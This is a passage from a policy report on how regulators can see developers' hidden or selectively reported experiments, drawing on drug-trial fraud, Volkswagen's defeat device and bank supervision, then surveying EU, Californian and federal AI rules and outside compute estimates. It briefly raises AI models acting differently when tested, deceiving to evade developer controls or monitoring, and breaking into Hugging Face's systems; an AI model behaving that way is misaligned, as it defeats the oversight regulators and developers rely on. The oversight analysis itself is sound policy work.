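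The antidepressant data fit this too. All six of the unpublished trials in the 2022 update lack a public registry number, compared with two of the 24 published ones. Registration and publication became more common over the same years, so registering a trial may not have led to its publication.

### Inspectors and falsified data

A complete file can still contain false data, so the FDA sends investigators to hospitals and clinics where trials took place to compare the submitted data with the original records. According to *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, one application can involve dozens or hundreds of doctors running the trial at different sites, and the agency usually inspects three to five of them. If one of a hundred sites invented its data and the FDA picked four at random, it would have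 a 4% chance of visiting that site. The real odds should be better, because the FDA uses a selection tool that ranks sites on 23 warning signs, such as unusual results, deaths and complaints.

The FDA has no full list of trial sites. One of its databases has over 350,000 names but covers only some of the doctors who have run trials since the 1990s. To work out what share of sites the FDA had inspected in fiscal years 2000 to 2005, HHS OIG, the health department's internal watchdog, had to estimate the total from a public register. It put the share at about 1%.

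FDA bioresearch inspections fell by nearly half after 2017, mostly because of the pandemic and a shortage of staff, and have since recovered. The agency's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* list 1,076 inspections, including 609 of doctors running trials. Only 15 of those 609 received the most serious classification, which calls for official action. *7-year FDA review finds improved GCP compliance* (Hayes, 2025) reports a lower rate, 0.3%, for 2,386 inspections tied to drug applications between 2017 and 2023.

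Those rates could mean that trials are mostly run honestly, or that the agency is lenient. Some of the investigators GAO interviewed were frustrated that problems they had found, such as doctors ignoring the trial's protocol, did not lead to a more serious classification. Published papers may also leave out what inspectors find. In *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), the journalist Charles Seife traced 57 published trials in which the FDA had found serious violations. According to Medical News Today, 22 of them involved false information, and only three of the 78 resulting papers mentioned any of the problems.

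Most of these visits take place after the research is over, so investigators check the records rather than watch the experiment. During the pandemic, the FDA also began reviewing documents remotely. Some investigators told GAO that the delay between a request and a reply gave a site time to edit its documents or write new ones.

The agency has caught some large frauds by other means. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that its version delivers the same amount of medicine as the original, and it often pays a contract laboratory to run the study. In March 2025 the FDA announced that one of these laboratories, Raptim Research in Navi Mumbai, India, had created false data that ended up in drug applications. Raptim had tested how quickly drugs pass through donated human skin. Skin varies from donor to donor, so the resulting curves should have varied too, but FDA analysts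 found almost identical curves from different donors in studies that Raptim had run for different clients. At nearly every point the paired curves were within 20% of each other, and often within 10%.

The FDA's letter to Raptim raises two further problems for any regulator that relies on a firm's records. An outside audit commissioned by Raptim found no evidence that anyone had reused samples, but the agency replied that it would not expect a laboratory's records to document how someone falsified data. The agency also objected to the number of repeated runs, because Raptim appeared to be "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until it gives the desired answer.

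FDA staff inspected work related to Raptim several times between 2019 and 2023, but the agency did not reach its conclusion until 2025. By then, pharmacies were already selling drugs that relied on the data. The FDA told the companies to repeat the studies and advised pharmacists not to substitute the affected generics automatically. It had no indication that the drugs were unsafe or didn't work.

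In *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications*, the FDA reviewer Ren (2026) lists public warnings about data integrity. Raptim is the sixth contract laboratory on the list since 2011. The presentation also describes another case, in which inspectors found a laboratory notebook listing pairs of participants with nearly identical results and recommended a wider investigation. Reviewers then examined every generic application with studies from that site and found that some products had failed in a larger study at another laboratory but passed in a smaller one at the suspect site.

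In both cases, several clients of the same laboratory had given the FDA measurements for individual donors or participants. The FDA could not have found the duplicates in a table of averages, and it might have missed them if the forger had added some random variation to each copy.

### After approval, and before any application

The FDA sees a drug most clearly while the company is waiting for a decision. Once the drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry its remaining research. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled 26 of those commitments and submitted eight more for review, leaving 60% outstanding. The AI Now Institute also finds that the agency's ability to act drops significantly after a product reaches the market, though doctors and insurers partly make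 up for this because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug they doubt.

Regulators also observe products less thoroughly when they fail before launch, as Carpenter and Ezell note. A company must notify the FDA before it tests a new drug on people in the United States, but according to GAO this duty does not cover research conducted entirely abroad. If such a trial goes badly and the company drops the drug, the FDA may never hear of it. So a company can legally run an experiment without the regulator's knowledge even under drug regulation, the model case for approval regulation.

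### Ten thousand studies in company files

American chemical law relies on firms to volunteer bad news. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that obtains evidence of a substantial risk from one of its chemicals must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately. The company decides for itself whether a study is alarming enough to report. Unlike a drug company, it was usually not seeking approval, so withholding a study had no consequences for it unless someone found out.

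In 1991 the EPA offered a partial amnesty called the Compliance Audit Program. Companies that searched their own files and handed over what they should have reported would pay a fixed penalty for each study, up to $1 million per company. The ordinary fine could reach $25,000 a day, so one study withheld for four years could in theory have cost $36 million. More than a hundred companies signed up and turned in more than 10,000 studies and reports.

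The 10,000 are documents that firms thought they might have been obliged to report and that the EPA had not received from them, in some cases for years. They are not a count of dangerous chemicals or deliberate cover-ups. A company that had reached the cap could add more studies for free and protect itself from later fines, so it had good reason to include doubtful cases. Inspectors did not find these documents. Firms handed them over because the agency had made disclosing them cheaper than continuing to withhold them.

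Companies did not disclose everything under the amnesty. In 2004 the EPA accused DuPont of withholding information about PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, including evidence from 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. DuPont settled the following year for $16.5 million. The EPA had learned much of what it knew from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had sued DuPont on behalf of a West Virginia farmer with dying cattle and obtained the company's internal documents through the courts.

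### The test that Volkswagen's cars could recognise

Volkswagen's case was different, because the regulator had seen the test and the numbers were real. Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, it must show that the car meets emission limits. The test takes place on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected when the car was being tested, using signs such as steering wheel position, speed and running time. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

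The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars with portable equipment. The group wanted to show that diesel cars could be clean on American roads and was not looking for fraud. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, which passed in the laboratory but far exceeded the limits on the road. The third, a BMW, mostly did well in both settings.

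The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix the software, but California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that the problem remained. Volkswagen kept making excuses for more than a year, until California and the EPA made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The company then admitted in September 2015 what it had done.

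The software had been written to pass the official test, so better access to that test would not have helped. Regulators needed a measurement that the software could not detect, and outsiders could make one because anybody can rent a car and drive it. Outsiders can do something similar with an AI model that is on sale, but not with one that its developer uses only in-house. Somebody at Volkswagen had to design the deception, whereas an AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without its developer intending or knowing it.

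### Examiners who never leave

A drug regulator learns about a product mainly from the file the company submits. Bank supervisors monitor the firm itself, through the quarterly reports and the tens of thousands of examiners that Carpenter and Ezell describe. At the largest American banks, some federal examiners work on the premises all year. The FDA had about 100 investigators for all its inspections of clinical research at the time of GAO's review. The banking model is attractive for AI because it does not depend on an application. Examiners can ask about something that a bank is already doing and never plans to sell.

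Resident examiners can still miss what a firm leaves out of its reports, and can know about a danger without stopping it. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives built up by traders in London. The bank had examiners on site, but it had left the portfolio out of its routine reports to them, and they began to grasp its size only after newspapers had written about it. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had seen its problems before it failed in March 2023. The bank had 31 open warnings from them when it collapsed, but they had not forced it to act in time.

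### Only the failures that surfaced

These cases are known only because they came to light. Duplicated curves exposed Raptim, an amnesty led the chemical companies to come forward, and a road test caught Volkswagen. Firms that were never found out are missing from the record. The cases therefore prove that companies can hide tests and results for years, even when the law forbids it. But they can't be used to estimate the share of experiments that stay hidden, which is the number that matters most for approval regulation. A low rate of detected fraud could mean that fraud is rare or that inspectors are bad at finding it.

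It is also hard to tell which safeguards were effective. Drug trials acquired registers, ethics boards, inspectors and statisticians over the same decades, partly in response to the same scandals, and no country removed one of them at random to measure its effect. The famous cases became famous because they were extreme, so they are poor guides to the ordinary developer, who may simply forget to record a test.

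### What made the experiments visible

With those cautions, the records still point to some arrangements that mattered, and AI has few of them.

Registration before testing probably matters most, because it lets someone notice when results are missing. The FDA could count registered trials without results, but the EPA had no list of toxicity studies and could not know how many it was missing until companies handed them over. AI developers have no comparable register of internal evaluations, and they run too many small tests to register each one like a clinical trial. A register would have to cover something larger, such as a planned series of tests on one model.

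Third parties made drug trials hard to conceal, and some of them must report problems. According to GAO, the FDA receives 600 to 800 reports a year of possible research misconduct, mostly from the ethics boards that must approve and monitor trials on people. No outside board has a similar duty to report problems with an AI company's internal evaluations. The AI Now Institute sees doctors and insurers as a second line of defence, but the equivalent in AI is immature and could not work at all for a model with no outside customers.

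The FDA used raw data to catch falsification at Raptim that inspections alone had not exposed. An AI regulator would likewise need full transcripts of what a model did in each test, because scores alone would be as little use as Raptim's averages. Preferably, it would have transcripts from several developers running the same test.

Penalties had mixed results. The threat of large fines did not stop chemical companies from withholding their studies, and a small, certain payment brought in more studies than that threat did. Volkswagen responded to the prospect of losing approval for a product it wanted to sell, and the same prospect makes drug companies report their failed trials. Approval regulation would give an AI regulator the same leverage, though mainly over public releases.

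Tests are easier to repeat in AI than in drug development. Nobody can rerun a drug trial on the same patients as if the first one had never happened, and repeating it with new patients takes years. A regulator with a copy of a model and the developer's test could repeat the test in hours or days, then change the questions and try again. That would not reveal a hidden experiment, but it would make a false result much harder to defend than it was for Raptim.

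## What the law entitles regulators to see

Drug companies show the FDA their failed trials because they can't sell the drug otherwise. As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States requires frontier AI developers to show regulators their failed experiments before they can sell a model. Developers must give officials notices and reports, and sometimes answer questions, but these duties vary a lot between regimes.

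The table covers the EU's AI Act, state laws, two presidential orders and three bills that Congress has not passed.

| Regime | What developers must tell officials | What officials may demand | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | That a model above 10²⁵ operations exists or soon will; serious incidents; a report on each model, from firms that signed the Code | Documents, further information, access to the model for the EU's own tests | Tests that nobody recorded or asked about; perhaps models never sold |
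| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026), with later laws in New York and Illinois | In California, serious incidents and summaries of risk assessments for models used in-house | In California, no special power to see tests or models | The results behind the summaries |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, repealed 2025) | Planned and current training runs above 10²⁶ operations; large computing clusters; red-team results | Records on the same subjects | Smaller runs and most other tests |
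| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Nothing | Nothing, though developers may offer up to 30 days of early access | Whatever a developer keeps back |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | Large developers' registration; incidents; catastrophic risk from in-house use | Unredacted records, but a licensed verifier sees them | Results the verifier doesn't pass on |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Safety frameworks and incidents | Tests by officials inside the company, before in-house use or release | Nearly everything for the first 18 months |
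| MONITOR Act (bill) | Enough to win approval before release | Tests by independent verifiers | Possibly models that a firm never tries to release |

### Europe's power to ask

The EU AI Act's obligations begin earlier than those of the state laws, with the existence of the model. A developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The developer must give notice within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan training runs of that size in advance, so the notice can arrive while training is still going on.

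The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, and to keep a technical file describing the evaluations and their results. Developers have to give this file to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules, only when it asks.

The AI Office gets information without asking mainly through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers sign as the simplest way to show that they comply. A signatory sends the Office a model report by the time it releases a model, or sends an interim version by then and the rest within 15 working days. The report covers the risks the developer looked for, the evaluations it ran and its reasons for going ahead. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask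 for more.

An official can use these samples to check whether a score reflects what the model did, much as FDA analysts did with Raptim's curves. But the samples don't show how many times the developer ran the test, because five answers drawn at random from the tenth attempt contain no sign of the previous nine.

The Office has to ask a developer for the number of attempts, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to insist on an answer. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand the technical file and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. That seems wide enough to cover how many times the developer ran a test and what it changed between runs. A firm that gives a false answer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself, or appoint experts to do it, if the documents aren't enough or if it wants to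 investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by deeper technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets it require a developer to fix problems or, in serious cases, to restrict or withdraw the model.

The AI Office has something like a veto over a model, but only after the model goes on sale. Developers don't need its approval first, and its powers help only if an official already suspects something worth asking about.

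Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that officials will often not know what to ask. The Code names the stages of development at which developers must disclose information, but largely lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. One example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes refused dangerous requests in tests of its capabilities. OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, reasoning that the model could have done the tasks. This is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but a developer that counted refusals as failures could report much lower scores from identical transcripts. Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where such judgment calls arise and to make every developer explain its choice at each one.

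That would make results easier to compare across companies. It would not address tests that the developer left out, though it might help officials ask better questions under Article 91.

### Models that nobody sells

The AI Act's powers may not reach a model that its developer uses only in-house. This became a practical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that a research model it had never released had "the broadest confirmed role in the incident". In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) starts from this case and argues that the Act may cover models kept in-house.

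The text of the EU AI Act supports arguments both for and against applying its rules for general-purpose models to a developer's internal research use. The rules apply to developers who place a model on the EU market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business. Using a model for your own research doesn't seem to fit that definition. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market.

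But under one of the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a product of its own. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. If an unreleased model writes much of the code for the next commercial one, the Commission could argue that this is essential to the product. The developer would reply that recitals help courts read a law but can't add duties to it, and that the research exemption would cover very little on the Commission's reading.

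The Commission's case looks strongest for a model that helps run an existing paid service, and weakest for a pure research model like the one in the Hugging Face incident. If the developer is right, it does not have to give notice that the model exists, and the AI Office has no clear basis for demanding the model's test results.

### What California hears about

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers' in-house use of their models. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators were involved.

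*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the reasoning. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then check their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later laws, and the paper says SB 53 shouldn't be treated as final.

Some of this evidence goes only to officials. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Officials therefore regularly get information about models that aren't on sale, which European law may not provide. But they see only summaries, like the drug dossiers that European regulators used to accept. Since the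 duty covers "any assessment", a developer that assessed nothing would have nothing to send, though it might be breaking its own published framework.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the state laws count a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring as an incident, while a federal draft from June 2026 left this out. California's version excludes deception that occurs during an evaluation designed to provoke it. The exclusion is reasonable because without it, every successful red-team exercise would produce an incident report and developers would run fewer of them. But it also means that a developer can watch its model deceive testers during such an evaluation and not have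 to report it as an incident.

SB 53 gives officials no special right to inspect a model or read the transcripts behind a summary. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company with billions in revenue could budget for such a penalty.

If a developer leaves an experiment out of its files, the people who ran it may be the only other source of information about it. SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to whoever made the report. These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who found a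 worrying result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

New York's RAISE Act, after amendments that brought it close to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. The Act has no whistleblower section, so AI company staff in New York depend on general labour law. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the Carnegie paper describes as similar to California's law. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares independent AI auditors, who would investigate whether a company follows its safety protocols and the law, to financial accounting firms.

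*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Even if the request fails, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which is how Robert Bilott learned about PFOA. However, lawsuits are a slow way to find out about an experiment, and they depend on someone deciding to sue.

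### The federal reporting duty that lapsed

The federal government was once entitled to see more than any state is now. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to report current and planned training, how they protected the model from theft, and who held its parameters. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

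Until the government had written its own guidance on red teaming, the order also required companies to report the results of any red-team testing they had done on certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Because the duty covered any such testing, the developer in the ten-tries example would have had to report all ten tries, including the failures, though officials would still have depended on the company's honesty.

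In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this reporting quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. As a result, nobody knows how well routine reporting would have worked or how many developers would have interpreted "any" broadly.

Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down, and paused training of its most capable models. Had the 2023 order still been in force, OpenAI would have had to tell the government which large runs it was conducting or planning, so officials would at least have had a list to check the pause against.

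### An offer of access, and a veto without a statute

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 replaced the duty with a voluntary arrangement that gives the government up to 30 days of early access. The administration finished the testing framework for this arrangement but did not publish it.

Critics with quite different politics nonetheless call the result licensing, because of the export controls on Anthropic's models and OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 that June. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI as saying at the time that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch, and had shared the names of the chosen partners with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch.

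The White House says all of this is voluntary. That is true of the order, since a company can legally decline to take part. It is less convincing as a description of June, because an official had just shut down an Anthropic product and OpenAI would have found a request from that official hard to refuse.

If sharing is voluntary, as the White House says, a developer can leave an evaluation out of what it shares without breaking the order. The government has shown that it can stop a release, but it hasn't gained a right to see the evidence it needs to decide whether to do so. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to show officials whatever will satisfy them. In the formal models, selective reporting was most useful to the firm under these conditions.

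Developers can also choose to end voluntary access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic was free to decide both matters itself, though both decisions may have been reasonable.

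On 29 September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump, who earlier that month had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". Lau and colleagues count the accord among the voluntary measures, and report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has since set a deadline for the accord, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

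That timetable is quick, and auditors could see far more than officials do now. How much reaches the government will depend more on the terms than on the hiring date. If an auditor read every test log but reported only to the company's board, officials would see no more than they do now. Under a voluntary accord, officials also could not fine a developer for missing the deadline.

### Three bills in Congress

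Three bills would replace this with law. According to Hashim and colleagues, under all three a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The bills differ on who would run the tests and when.

The oldest bill is the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the version of 23 July, which went to two House committees. Under that version, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would register with a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and pay for a yearly compliance audit. They would report critical safety incidents and any catastrophic risk from their models, including from internal use. The largest would also have to retain an independent verification organisation,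 a government-licensed private firm that could see unredacted records and assessments at any time.

The government would see much less than the verifier. The verifier would have to notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of deciding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, only the verifier and the developer would see the raw results, and officials would work from the audit and incident reports.

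The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, for up to 45 days provisionally and for 90 days after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to justify the order at any hearing, whereas a drug company has to persuade the FDA to approve its drug. Under the July text, a model would therefore go ahead if the Secretary heard nothing about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that this leaves the decision to release a dangerous model with its developer, and that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report to officials.

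The July bill also defined large developers partly by sales. They would need gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years. A laboratory with no rich parent company that spent $5 billion on a model and sold nothing would not have to register or hire an auditor. It would still have to report critical incidents, but it would have no release to write a transparency report about. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds by rule, which would exempt more firms, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. California's revenue threshold leaves a similar gap. Drug law has no such gap because the duty to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people doesn't depend on past sales.

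Trahan has since revised the bill, and her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues say it is the least prescriptive of the three current bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but none of the current bills overrides stronger state laws.

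The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in giving officials direct access. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone inside or outside the company used them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

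SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, limit how fast developers' models grow in capability, or what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. These rules would be hard to enforce. To know whether a model's abilities are growing too quickly, someone has to measure them the same way repeatedly during development and know about every version.

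The sponsors describe their bill more modestly. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) mentions safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy promises "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. Beyer was still asking experts for comments on the text. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take effect after 18 months. OpenAI went from the limited preview of GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra in less than five months. At that pace, several models would come out before the evaluators started work.

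Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it the closest of the three to approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as under FRONTIER.

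MONITOR gives developers the strongest incentive to report because they need to produce evidence to get approval. SAFE gives officials the best chance of noticing what a developer didn't report, and of seeing a model before the developer uses it internally. Hashim and colleagues rank SAFE as the strongest bill. That seems right for observability, though a regime that combined SAFE's evaluators with MONITOR's approval requirement would be stronger than either.

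None of these bills is close to passing. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

### Officials inside the company

The idea of putting evaluators inside AI companies spread quickly in the autumn of 2026. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted the law to require them everywhere. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in frontier laboratories. Articles 91 to 93 allow requests, evaluations and corrective measures, but not a permanent presence, so the plan would probably need new legislation or the companies' consent.

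These proposals differ in who employs the evaluator. SAFE's evaluators would work for the government, while Amodei's commitment concerns third parties. A company that invites an evaluator in can usually also decide what the evaluator sees. An official with a statutory right of access can keep that access without staying on good terms with the developer.

A resident evaluator could help with several problems that reports can't solve. An evaluator who is present while a team tests a model may learn about the runs that never reach a summary, the models the company dropped, and the ones it uses only in-house. But resident evaluators can still miss things, as resident examiners at JPMorgan missed the bank's London portfolio in 2012.

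The same could easily happen in AI. An evaluator who was allowed into a company's building but had no access to its computing cluster would learn little about its experiments. Evaluators need a legal right to access the job scheduler, which records what runs on the chips, as well as stored versions of models and the logs of their tests. If the final text of a law doesn't name such records, the evaluator and the company's lawyers will have to argue about each one.

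### Staff and skill

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that a right to demand test results is of little use if nobody at the regulator can interpret them. It is responding to OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, which includes evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits. All of these rely on methods that don't exist yet. The institute adds that a mandatory test by CAISI binds a developer only as far as CAISI has the capacity to run it.

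The July FRONTIER Act would have given its new Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, covering developers' frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model count as substantial. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions section. The post also describes CAISI as under-resourced and losing staff. That is one writer's opinion, but writing three sets of rules in six months would strain even a well-staffed agency.

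California's reports go to an office that usually handles emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes. The office has begun to acquire some expertise, and one of the Carnegie report's authors now works there. Another has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has gone to OpenAI. Three people are too few to establish a pattern in the labour market, but anyone who can judge a frontier evaluation can also get a job running them, and the companies can pay more. The Carnegie report says California still needs a stronger system of evaluation.

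Private verifiers are partly meant to avoid this problem, because developers would pay the salaries and the state would only have to license the firms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals all turned to outside assessment during the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects such a market to take years to develop. The verifiers would also draw on the same small pool of specialists and depend on the companies they examine for their income. The July FRONTIER Act would have required GAO to report to Congress every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the AI industry, evidently because of this danger.

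## Estimating training runs and experiments from outside

Regulators can learn some things about AI training without relying on developers' reports. The chips that train a frontier model fill buildings that satellites can photograph, and they use as much power as a town. Outsiders have long used such evidence to estimate the compute behind models whose developers publish almost nothing. These estimates are fairly good for identifying which companies could have trained a frontier model, but much less useful for determining what a company did with its chips.

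### Two ways to count operations

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two standard methods, as does *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of models, chips and data centres.

One method starts from the model's size and its training data. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. That gives

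training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the inputs, but most frontier developers no longer publish them. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so an outsider who counts all of them could overestimate the compute several times over. Some people try to infer the missing numbers by questioning the model. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) describes scoring models on obscure facts to estimate their size, since a larger model can memorize more of them. Shankar warns that some of the resulting speculation could be totally wrong, because there is little public information to check it against.

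The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data and for each other, and some break down. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It assumes less for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. These are educated guesses. In one dataset that Epoch AI analysed, only 22 models had a utilisation estimate.

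OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shows how uncertainty in several inputs widens an estimate. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the low figures for chips and days give about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the high figures give about 5.6 × 10²⁶. The utilisation figure could also be wrong, although the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. For Sora Turbo, OpenAI's video model, the estimate ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, a factor of a hundred, while the thresholds in European and Californian law differ by only a factor of ten.

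### One cluster, one run or thousands

Suppose an outsider somehow knows the hardware exactly. A company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second,

or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day. The cluster passes 10²⁵ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in 29, and after 90 days it has performed about 3.1 × 10²⁶. At 15% utilisation it would need 77 days to reach 10²⁶.

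That total is the same however the company divides the work. It could be a single run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, 34 runs of 9 × 10²⁴ each (just under the European threshold), or about 3,100 small experiments of 10²³ each. The company might also have trained nothing and spent all 90 days answering customers' questions. A utility with second-by-second readings might be able to tell one synchronised run from a mixture of small jobs, but a quarterly electricity bill would look much the same.

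Internal evaluations are too small to detect from outside. Suppose a developer gives the 200-billion-parameter model 10,000 questions about dangerous biology, and the model writes 10,000 tokens in answer to each. Using a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the whole test takes 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which the cluster can do in one second. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens would take about 30 seconds. Real jobs run less efficiently and on fewer chips, but no plausible correction for this would make them visible. The developer in the earlier example, who ran a test ten times and reported one pass, would have used about ten seconds of the cluster's time.

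### What buildings, power and contracts reveal

Outsiders can learn about facilities from satellite images, which can show when a building goes up and how much cooling equipment stands beside it. The cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power the chips inside can use. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI worked from a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and estimated the number of chips partly from satellite images.

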